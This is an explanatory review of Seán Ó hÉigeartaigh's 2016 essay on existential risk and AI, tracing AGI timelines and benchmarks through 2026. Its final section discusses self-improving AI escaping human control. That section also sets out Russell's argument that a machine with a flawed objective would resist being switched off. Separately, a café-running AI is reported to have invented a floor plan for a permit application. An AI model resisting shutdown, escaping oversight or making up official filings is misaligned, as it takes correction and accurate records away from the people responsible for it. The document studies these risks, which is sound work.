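# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay "Technological Wild Cards" and its expectations about AI

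## The essay and what it means by a technological wild card

"Technological Wild Cards: Existential Risk and a Changing Humanity" is an essay about technologies powerful enough to end human civilization or change its course. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it while he was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre for research on dangers that could wipe out humanity. He has a doctorate in genomics from Trinity College Dublin and led research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2011 to 2015, according to CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre. The essay appeared in *The Next Step: Exponential Life*, a book from the Spanish bank BBVA about fast-moving technologies and their possible effects on the human species. Artbook's *The Next Step* lists twenty contributors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell,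 the economist Robin Hanson and the astronomer Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders. According to CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, Ó hÉigeartaigh was acting director of CSER from 2021 to 2023 and now directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge programme on the global risks and governance of advanced AI.

The essay is undated, but two remarks in the Spanish edition from BBVA OpenMind, the bank's online publishing arm, place its completion in the autumn of 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the Partnership on AI, an industry body announced on 28 September 2016, as newly announced. He also notes that, as he wrote, North Korea had carried out its most ambitious nuclear test so far, which took place on 9 September. The English paperback followed on 29 March 2017, according to Wordery's *The Next Step* (2017). The essay's views on AI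 are therefore those of a specialist in late 2016, about half a year before the book came out.

### Existential risks and recoverable disasters

Ó hÉigeartaigh takes his central definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An existential risk is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. His endnote cites Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which has slightly different wording and describes an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The version with "desirable" comes from a 2013 paper, which Ó hÉigeartaigh cites in *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the field. The added adjective matters because somebody has to decide which developments are desirable.

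The definition covers two cases. In the first, a cataclysm kills everybody and perhaps also leaves the planet unable to host intelligent life. In the second, some people survive, but in conditions that rule out further progress. The essay's example is runaway climate change that leaves a few survivors scattered around the poles, with too little to live on for science, technology and culture to advance. The second case is much harder to identify than the first because the damage has to be permanent, and nobody looking at a ruined society could tell whether it would never recover or would recover in two thousand years.

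Ó hÉigeartaigh finds some comfort in how few events could do either thing. Leaving aside supervolcanoes and asteroids, his more plausible candidates are nuclear winter, extreme warming or cooling, the release of a designed pathogen, and the release of an organism that radically alters how the planet works. More speculatively, he adds new kinds of weapons, AI out of human control, and physics experiments nobody can yet foresee. His list of disasters from which civilization could probably recover in the long run is much longer, and includes milder warming, collapsing ecosystems, widespread famine, most pandemics, and even a world war with conventional arms. This distinction follows Bostrom, who separated "terminal" global risks from "endurable" ones and put moderate warming and conventional world war among the endurable.

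But Ó hÉigeartaigh does not treat this distinction as a reason to ignore catastrophes that humanity could endure. Food, energy and water systems depend on one another, and the networks that absorb a bad local harvest can carry a catastrophic shock from one system to the next. If the water supply from the Himalayas ran out, he would expect drought, crop failure and mass famine, then financial crisis and large-scale migration, then regional wars that could turn nuclear. Only the last of these steps might be existential. Nine years later he still held this view, and added that it would be very hard for even several catastrophes combined to cause total extinction.

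### What makes a wild card

In forecasting, a wild card is ordinarily an unlikely event with enormous effects. KurzweilAI's *Wild Cards* (2001), an extract from a futurist's book, defines the term this way, as does *Appendix 2* (2015), a Cambridge University Press text whose examples include China's turn to a market economy, as seen from before 1979. Ó hÉigeartaigh instead uses the term for a technological advance large enough to change the course of human civilization by itself. His definition doesn't require low probability, so a wild card can be an advance that is likely or has already happened.

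Ó hÉigeartaigh's model case is a past one, the arrival of nuclear weapons, which he writes changed geopolitics instantly and irreversibly. They also changed the nature of global risk, because many conflicts could now escalate quite quickly to a large-scale exchange of missiles. The existential danger comes from the aftermath of the blasts. Burning targets would throw vast quantities of particles into the upper atmosphere, causing a long period of darkness and cold. Harvests would fail around the world, and humanity could end up extinct or close to it. Experts disagreed about how many weapons this would take, but he thought the remaining arsenals would probably be enough.

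"Instantly" describes the political change better than the physical danger. The few bombs of 1945 could not have caused a nuclear winter, and Bostrom dates the serious existential risk to the later build-up of American and Soviet arsenals. The claim that nuclear weapons could cause extinction has also weakened. In the 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, and another team's prediction of far less soot and milder effects. He judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Nuclear weapons are still a wild card, because the definition requires a technology to change the course of civilization, which it can do without being able to kill everyone.

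The change can also be for the better. The physics behind the bomb also gave the world nuclear power, which Ó hÉigeartaigh counts as a workable carbon-neutral alternative to fossil fuels. Such science is dual use, meaning it serves both peaceful and destructive ends. He also credits nuclear weapons with pushing states to cooperate more than they ever had before, and suggests that without them the world might already have fought a third world war.

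Ó hÉigeartaigh names three fields that might produce the next wild cards, all of them dual use. The first is bioengineering, which includes modifying viruses and bacteria and creating organisms with new abilities. The second is geoengineering, meaning large technological interventions in the climate. The third is AI, which he suggests may be the boldest of the three because everything humans have achieved in shaping the world to their purposes has been a product of intelligence.

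On AI he relies on a distinction that the rest of the argument needs:

- **Narrow AI** matches or beats humans only in limited, well-specified areas. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the great majority of the systems of 2016 here, including those that translated languages or trimmed the energy use of Google's servers. They lacked the general ability to solve problems in a real-world setting and carry lessons over to new situations, which he grants to humans, dogs and even rats.
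- **General AI** would match or beat humans across the range of problems and environments that humans can handle.
- **Superintelligence** would greatly exceed human ability in most or all areas.

These definitions are based on the breadth and level of a system's performance. They leave open how the system works inside and whether it has anything like experience. A system could beat most people at a very wide range of tasks and still fail at some that a child can do, and the essay contains no rule for classifying such a system. The essay also gives no date for the arrival of general AI.

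### The comparison with natural risks

According to the English abstract of BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards*, the greatest risks "may be a result of our own scientific and civilizational progress". Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in the body of the essay, where he writes that the biggest risks of the coming era are overwhelmingly likely to come from human activity and from a collective failure to restrain human power. He argues that natural threats, such as asteroids, are rare and that their odds hardly change on the timescale of a civilization, whereas human-made threats are new and grow as tools become more powerful.

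He supports the first half with two figures. The impact that wiped out the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago, or 660,000 centuries, and he puts the odds of another such event within a lifetime at one in a million. One event in 660,000 centuries is about 1.5 in a million per century, so his estimate is sound as a rough order of magnitude. A single interval is weak evidence for a rate, but if impacts of this size arrive at random, even the highest plausible rate is tiny. A gap that long makes a rate above about 4.5 in a million per century implausible at the usual 95 per cent level.

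Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that geologists expect another massive eruption at Yellowstone some time in the next 20,000 to 40,000 years. Spread evenly, that is a chance of one in 200 to one in 400 per century. He calls both this probability and that of the impact very low, although the eruption is 1,650 to 3,300 times as likely.

| Event | Interval or annual odds | Odds per century | Where the figure comes from |
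|---|---|---|---|
| Impact like the dinosaurs' | 66 million years | about 1 in 660,000 | BBVA OpenMind |
| Massive Yellowstone eruption | 20,000–40,000 years | 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 | BBVA OpenMind |
| Eruption on the scale of Toba | 60,000–6 million years | 1 in 600 to 1 in 60,000 | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| Human extinction from any natural cause | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below about 1 in 8,700 | ÓhÉigeartaigh |

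The argument survives because an eruption need not cause extinction. The bound in the last row of the table comes from the track record of the genus *Homo*, which has lived through many eruptions. If that bound holds and Yellowstone erupts at the rate given in the essay, at most one such eruption in about 22 to 43 could wipe out the species, and the true share may be far smaller. Toba, in Indonesia, also suggests that humans can survive very large eruptions. It threw out an estimated 2,800 cubic kilometres of material some 75,000 years ago, a hundred times as much as the eruption behind the "year without a summer" of 1816. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned, as a disputed idea, that Toba might have killed most humans then alive. By 2025 he reported that newer evidence made a near-extinction unlikely.

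The comparison has one real flaw. Eruptions may be no more frequent than they used to be, but their consequences can change, because a species that feeds itself through global supply chains is vulnerable in ways that scattered foragers were not. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who cautions for this reason against reading too much into the long survival of *Homo*. The 2016 essay's account of fragile networks also implies that a natural hazard can do its worst damage through weaknesses that people have built.

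The essay gives no number for human-made risk. The best-known estimate came later, from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, with most of the risk from AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to treat this figure as partly guesswork. It covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, so it is not strictly comparable with the table. Even if Ord's estimate were a hundred times too high, one in 600 would still be about fourteen times the bound on natural risk. The essay's ranking of human-made risk above natural risk is much more secure than any estimate of human-made risk.

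### Petrov and the coin

Ó hÉigeartaigh opens with a case that he thinks shows how much humanity's safety has depended on luck. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was monitoring the early-warning system for nuclear attack from a secret bunker outside Moscow. Tension was high because Soviet jets had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. The system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov wondered why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and with no further information he reported a false alarm. Sunlight glinting off clouds at an unusual angle had triggered the warnings.

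There were other such incidents. A flock of geese once set off a warning, and in 1995 a Norwegian weather rocket led to the nuclear briefcase being opened in front of Boris Yeltsin. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that if each of these had been a coin toss, humanity has gambled with its life for seventy years and had astonishing luck. He made the point again when BBVA presented the book in Barcelona in November 2017. "We have been very lucky," he told the audience, according to *Humanity is (still) at risk of extinction* (Madridejos and Catanzaro, 2017), and he compared work on such risks to insuring a house that one does not expect to burn down.

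The coin-toss image is conditional. If each incident has a probability *p* of ending in war, and the incidents are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten incidents at even odds, that is one in 1,024. Either humanity was that lucky, or the probability per incident was well below one half, which is easier to believe. At *p* = 5 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60 per cent, so having survived them favours 5 per cent over a coin toss by roughly 600 to one. A lower probability also fits the Petrov incident, because his report was one step in a chain and other people could have stopped a launch after him.

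Survival is unreliable evidence about these risks, however, because nobody would be around to look back if one of them had killed everyone. This objection applies fully to extinction but less to nuclear war, which would probably leave billions of people alive to record it. The lack of any such record is therefore some evidence that the odds of nuclear war were not very high.

The coin toss is a bad estimate, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry doesn't depend on it, because the incidents would be dangerous even at much lower odds. Ten incidents that each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war would together have a 40 per cent chance of doing so.

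### Cremer and Kemp's objection

The sharpest criticism of this way of thinking came partly from inside CSER, where Luke Kemp is a research associate. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) attacked what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. A longer version appeared under the same title as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). They mainly criticise Bostrom and Ord, but much of what they object to is also in Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay.

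Cremer and Kemp first address Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which ties desirable development to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible control over nature. By that standard, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they want scholars to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. Ó hÉigeartaigh is open to this criticism because he adopts Bostrom's definition unchanged and counts the chance to expand among the stars as part of what the survivors at the poles have lost.

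Another complaint is about technological determinism, the assumption that technology advances on a path politics can do little to change. If dangerous inventions are coming anyway, people can only prepare for them, and bans or moratoriums are no longer considered. Cremer and Kemp offer a counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile weather modification, and seems to have held back further research. The essay's definition of a wild card does lean towards determinism, because it describes technology as changing history *by itself*, but the essay as a whole is less consistent. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports the views of people who think some of the work on viruses and the climate should not go ahead. For AI, he calls for research and planning over the decades before it arrives, so that the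 transition goes well, and never raises the option of not building it.

Cremer and Kemp also think researchers in the field go down a list of hazards asking whether each could kill everybody, when disasters actually unfold through a society's exposure to a hazard, its vulnerabilities and its response. The essay has a good answer to this criticism. About half of it covers climate, soil, species loss and population, and how each affects the others, and Ó hÉigeartaigh states outright that considering such challenges in isolation makes no sense. His Himalayan example is a cascade of the kind Cremer and Kemp want people to study.

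Ó hÉigeartaigh also partly anticipates Cremer and Kemp's demand for democracy. He writes that decisions with long-term consequences cannot be left to a small group or reflect the values of only a few, since the technologies may affect everyone on the planet. He would involve scientists, funders, regulators, campaign groups and the people who will live with the results, but he offers no procedure by which those people could overrule the experts. He also sets aside the exploitation of poorer countries as beyond the scope of the chapter. Cremer and Kemp would probably reject his reason, which is that the survival of the species depends more on the resilience of the best-off than on the vulnerability of the worst-off.

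His later work has moved some way towards their view. In the 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh keeps as far as possible to "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen", and puts the ethics in a short separate section, much as they had recommended. He still goes through the hazards one by one, but he follows them with a section on combined stresses. He also cites a 2024 paper he co-wrote to argue that early research, by concentrating on hazards, had neglected amplification and vulnerability.

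## How far off general AI seemed, and what has happened since

Ó hÉigeartaigh devotes only a few sentences to when general AI might arrive. In the Spanish edition from BBVA OpenMind, he writes that nobody yet knows how far away such a breakthrough is or how hard the fundamental problems will be, and that experts disagree widely. He isn't certain that it will happen at all. The only guides he names are trends in what AI can do, trends in hardware, and expert opinion about the key problems still to solve. He warns that people who forecast from evidence like this should not expect to be right even most of the time.

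Ó hÉigeartaigh is a little more definite about how far ahead to plan. If superintelligent AI is plausible this century, he wants research and planning in the decades before it. For future technologies in general, he would concentrate on ideas that could plausibly arrive within half a century, or by about 2066, counting from 2016. Near the end of the essay he goes further, saying it is realistic to expect that people could, during this century, develop agents with an intelligence fundamentally alien to ours and perhaps far superior to it in "some or most" areas. This falls short of a forecast of general AI, because "some" areas could include narrow skills such as the board game Go, at which a computer had already beaten the world champion in early 2016.

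### The brain as proof

Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests a distance only once, when he turns to the human brain. Spelled out, his reasoning has four premises:

1. The human brain has general intelligence, so general intelligence is possible.
2. The brain is the only such proof that anyone has to start from.
3. To reproduce its key functions, people must first understand it in some depth.
4. That understanding will take decades of further advances.

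Concluding from this that general AI is decades away requires a fifth premise, that no other route is quicker than copying the brain, which Ó hÉigeartaigh never asserts. The brain's existence shows that general intelligence is possible, but not how many ways there are to achieve it.

Martin Rees makes the same point in his chapter of the book, *Interstellar Travel and Post-Humans* (BBVA OpenMind). He reports that some researchers wanted to reverse-engineer the brain, while others thought this as misguided as designing a flying machine by copying how birds flap their wings. Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark about a fundamentally alien intelligence fits the second camp better, since a copied brain would be about the least alien machine possible. But he mentions no other route in the passage about the brain, so a reader could understandably have concluded that general AI was decades away.

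The third premise is also open to doubt. Robin Hanson, an economist, wrote his chapter about brain emulations, or "ems". As he describes in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth*, published by MIT Technology Review, engineers would make an em by scanning a particular brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. They would need good models of individual cells and a complete map, but not a theory of how the whole brain reasons or remembers. Hanson thought the necessary computing, scanning and cell modelling technologies would probably be ready within about a century.

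Ó hÉigeartaigh's fourth premise has held up well. Brain mapping has advanced since he wrote the essay, but from a very low base. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 84,000 neurons and about half a billion connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram is also not enough to emulate a brain, because it leaves out much of how each cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but they have not been able to reproduce the whole animal's behaviour from it alone.

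### What others expected in 2016

Rees expected machines to surpass more and more human abilities, and thought people disagreed mainly about the speed. Some foresaw an "intelligence explosion" this century, while "the cautious among us think these transformations may take centuries". He had been slightly firmer a year earlier in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (Rees, 2015), where he wrote that the cautious envisaged centuries "rather than decades". But in a published version of his Nierenberg Prize Lecture, he allowed for either timescale. He was surer that autonomous robots would transform society within the century, even if they were still only "idiot savants" by then.

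In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) also wrote that robots might take centuries to become better than humans at almost all tasks. He proposed weighting tasks by what people pay to get them done. By that measure humans were far more valuable than robots in 2016, and they still are. In mid-2026 the large AI companies' revenue was more than $50 billion a year, far below one per cent of what the world pays its workers. This measure understates how much work AI does, though, because AI is cheap. Redwood Research estimated that AI cost around 3 per cent as much as people on a set of software tasks, so a dollar spent on AI there buys about as much work as $33 spent on people.

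The best evidence of what AI researchers thought comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016 and published the next year as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than the essay sets for general AI, which only has to match people. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and an even chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

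The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could take over every occupation, the even-odds date was 122 years away, 77 years later than for every task. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In a 2023 round with 2,778 researchers, the even-odds date for every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round, while the date for every occupation was 2116.

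Ó hÉigeartaigh's half-century horizon therefore ended slightly after the date by which researchers in 2016 gave even odds of general AI. He was less inclined than Rees or Hanson to think in centuries, but his view was not unusual.

### Broad ability without a copied brain

AI developers have since made systems with very broad abilities without copying a brain. Modern AI uses artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by biology, but Stone (2024) stresses in *AI versus the human brain* that the resulting systems are not anything like human brains.

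AI companies developed their training methods in stages, according to an essay on forecasts by 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on AI. They first trained models to predict the next word in huge collections of human writing, then used people's ratings of the models' answers to turn them into helpful assistants. From late 2024 they trained the models by trial and error on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and gave them much more time to think before answering. Each method gave diminishing returns as the companies put ten, a hundred or a thousand times more computing power into it, and each time they found another to scale up.

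An attentive reader of *The Next Step* could have anticipated some of this. Rees wrote that advances in processing power had let machine learning "take off", and that computers learned to recognise faces by working through millions of images, which is "not the way babies learn". Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to watch hardware and capability trends would also have helped, though his remarks on the brain would not.

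Whether this approach will produce general AI is still disputed. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported for the news agency AFP in March 2025 that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce it. The results since then count against the sceptics but don't settle the matter. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that experts in late 2025 expected AI agents to need some major new idea, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, before they could do significant work. Within two months, programmers were leaving them to carry out whole projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no such idea. The companies had used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes at each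 step of a long task.

### From less than a rat to late 2026

In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh judged AI worse than a rat at general problem-solving. By late 2026 AI was no longer confined to narrow tasks, but it still had trouble with messy real-world work and with learning on the job.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from 40 benchmarks into an index of what the best models can do. According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after models trained to reason at length arrived in September 2024. Costs also fell. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question on computing to pass ARC-AGI-1, a test of reasoning puzzles that most people find easy. 80,000 Hours reports that a year later OpenAI matched that performance for $11 per question.

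In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model worked through the possible approaches one by one and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few were trying to refute it. Wiblin reports that one mathematician had started on the same approach but gave up because the work was so complicated and might have led nowhere.

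Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check the answers. Work in an ordinary job is messier, and there the record is much weaker. Wiblin goes through several attempts to measure the difference:

- **Well-specified office tasks.** OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat human experts about 40 per cent of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time, although the later graders were themselves AI systems.
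- **Software tasks of increasing length.** The evaluation group METR measures how long a task would take a human professional if an AI succeeds at it half the time. By mid-2026 the best models had reached 12 to 24 hours. A 50 per cent success rate hides a lot of variation, because by METR's rule of thumb the AI always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.
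- **A simulated business.** In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Models ended with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000.
- **A real business.** The company Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and found its way through Swedish bureaucracy, but also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no means of cooking them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

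One unprofitable café is weak evidence, since many cafés opened by humans fail too. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that appeared in mid-2026, is closer to an ordinary office job. It gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, which requires sorting through thousands of disorganised files and balancing the demands of different people. Claude Fable 5 did best and handled many parts well, but according to Wiblin it completed every part of a task only about 3 per cent of the time.

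The comparison with a rat has become strange. No rat could do anything on the list above, and few humans could match the models at several of the tasks. But a rat learns from a handful of experiences and keeps learning all its life, whereas AI models, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in January 2026, don't improve over their first months in a job the way a new employee does. The models of late 2026 are far too broad to count as narrow AI under the essay's definitions, but their abilities are still too uneven for general AI.

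### Why the forecasts swung

Forecasts for general AI moved in both directions within eighteen months. They shortened at the start of 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought general AI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something comparable in two or three years.

Expected timelines to general AI lengthened again in the second half of 2025. People in the industry had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers would make them better at everything else, but it mostly didn't. A model that had become much better at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight. 80,000 Hours also attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking time, which looked like a gain that companies could make only once. They could go from no thinking time to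 a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to give every question ten or a hundred minutes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

The mood then reversed over the winter, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 convinced many programmers that AI agents had become useful. Further releases followed in February 2026. The worry about thinking time also eased. Wiblin, who had shared it in January, largely withdrew it in July after seeing Redwood's 3 per cent figure. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a human longer.

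By July, Wiblin had shortened his own forecast by about a year, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the field closely. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". Other informed people still thought superintelligence was 15, 20 or 25 years away. They disagree mainly about messy work, and in particular about whether training on problems with checkable answers will eventually improve performance on problems without them. Progress may also slow if general AI has not arrived by about 2030, because AI will by then be using so large a share of the world's chips that companies can no longer grow by taking them from other industries.

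Excitement and gloom moved the typical forecast by a couple of years, which is small compared with a disagreement of two decades. May's geometry result did not change Wiblin's forecast. He now assumes AI will become superhuman at mathematics, and pays more attention to whether it can run a café or a shop.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's later view

In a podcast interview in April 2025, London Futurists' *Human extinction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh said that a year earlier he had bet another scholar, at roughly even odds, that general AI would not exist by 2030. He added that he might not hold the same view a year later. He also went along with forecasts that had been converging on 15 to 40 years, or 2040 to 2065 counting from 2025, with a long tail beyond that. He was more conservative than the heads of the AI companies, but progress had been so quick that he was reluctant to dismiss their dates.

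He also proposed tracking how long a task AI can complete unaided and how much it contributes to AI research, instead of watching for a single arrival date. Some researchers doubt that general AI is a coherent idea or that it will arrive at one moment. He thought the key point might be when humans stop being the limiting factor in AI development. In 2016 he had only been able to recommend watching capability trends in general.

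Ó hÉigeartaigh told AFP in March 2025 that even if company leaders were too optimistic and general AI came much later, it deserved serious thought "because it would be the biggest thing that would ever happen". He said people would make some plans if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. He also said companies are more optimistic than universities because researchers who believe in the power of current techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies.

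### Judging a forecast that has no date

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no date for general AI in 2016, so events cannot show that his estimate was too early or too late. But his claims about how uncertain the timing was, where progress might come from and how far ahead to plan can still be judged.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement that nobody knew when general AI would arrive was easy to make, and no arrival date could refute it. It deserves some credit because other people were more confident. Some leaned towards centuries, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil, according to Rees, expected intelligent machines to "take over" within fifty years. A decade later, with far more evidence, well-informed forecasters still disagree by about twenty years. But probabilities would have been more useful, because readers could have compared them with what happened. The researchers in Grace's survey, for example, gave their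 higher bar a 10 per cent chance of being met by 2025, and it wasn't.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's expectations were least accurate about the route to general AI. He was right that brain science had decades to go, but this turned out to have very little bearing on how far off general AI was, and it was the only thing in the essay that resembled an estimate of this.

His planning horizon of half a century from 2016 has held up much better. It covers the one-to-four-year forecasts of 2026, the 25-year forecasts, and all of his own later range. Someone who planned on centuries would have had good reason to leave the problem to later generations. But a horizon only sets an outer limit, and doesn't show that general AI might arrive early in the period. If it arrives in 2028, the world will have had twelve years to prepare since the essay, rather than the decades Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for.

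## Self-improving AI and the loss of human control

In BBVA OpenMind's *El próximo paso*, the Spanish edition of the book, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that if AI ever reaches human-level general intelligence, there are reasons to think it could advance to superintelligence very fast. Such a rapid change would make the preceding decades of preparation less useful.

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that advanced general AI could quickly improve AI's own hardware and software. He even finds it conceivable that AI systems could do high-level AI research themselves, which would allow a cycle of self-improvement in which better AI produces still better AI. He says a growing number of experts fear that such a cycle could soon lead to very powerful systems that humans cannot control.

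Ó hÉigeartaigh hedges every step from general AI to the loss of human control, and he reports the last one as other people's fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general AI has a 70 per cent chance of speeding up work on AI, and that each later step (AI doing the research, a cycle forming, a fast jump to superintelligence, escape from control) has a 70 per cent chance given the one before. The whole chain then has a chance of about 17 per cent. The overall risk of losing control could be higher, because people could also lose control of an AI that had improved slowly.

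Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Someone with full control of a superintelligent system could still do terrible things with it, so reliable control of AI would remove only part of the risk. He thinks the risk could exceed that of any technology in history. He expects the possible benefits to be just as exceptional, and paraphrases the founders of Google DeepMind, who hoped to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

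### Russell's chain reaction and his chapter

Ó hÉigeartaigh reports, without giving a source, that Stuart Russell has compared runaway self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, his own chapter of the book, Russell instead uses the chain reaction to argue against AI researchers who call human-level AI impossible. He recounts that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day. On self-improvement, Russell cites I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

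The comparison is still a good one because a chain reaction has a threshold, and self-improving AI may have one too. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes more than one further split on average, the reaction grows exponentially. If it causes fewer than one, the reaction dies out.

However fast an AI improved, it would escape human control only if it also acted against the wishes of the people who made it, and the essay doesn't explain why it would. Russell's explanation is that engineers give a machine an objective, but nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about, so the objective will probably be slightly wrong. A more capable machine then pursues the wrong objective more effectively. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, whatever its objective is. Even a coffee-fetching robot with no fear of death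 would have a reason to resist, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only purpose is to realise human values, but which start out unsure what those values are and learn about them from the choices people make. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot lets the owner decide, and she stops only the bad plan, the average is 6, so the robot does best by leaving her able to switch it off. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting her decide.

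The example also shows that the result depends on how well the owner judges her own interests. If she often misjudged them, there would be much less reason to defer to her. Russell claims a proof only for simple cases, under assumptions he calls reasonable "if not strictly true". He admits that people are irrational and inconsistent, that they disagree with one another, and that some of them are evil.

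### When a cycle accelerates

A simple model, which is an illustration and does not come from the essay, shows where the threshold for self-improvement might lie. Let *A* be AI's capability, for example the amount of research it can do on a fixed number of chips, and let *E* be the effort that goes into improving it. Suppose that

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and at lower values some of the extra work is wasted, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another. The exponent β measures how much harder each improvement becomes once researchers have found the easy ones.

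With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. But if AI supplies the effort, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
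|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 100% | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 115% | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold. In the accelerating case, they take nearly six years if the first takes a year, or six months if the first takes a month, so a cycle can accelerate without being sudden. Below the threshold for acceleration, progress slows but doesn't die out as a chain reaction would.

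This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort keeps pace with capability. AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as ideas, and a smarter AI does not automatically have more chips. In the table's accelerating case, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6. With those values, if each doubling of capability raised effective effort by only 62 per cent, each doubling would take about 3 per cent longer than the last. Whether there is an explosion or a slowdown therefore depends on small changes in numbers that nobody knows well.

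### AI as an AI researcher

AI systems doing AI research were only conceivable in 2016, but by 2026 they were doing some of it, and doing it well where a computer could score the results.

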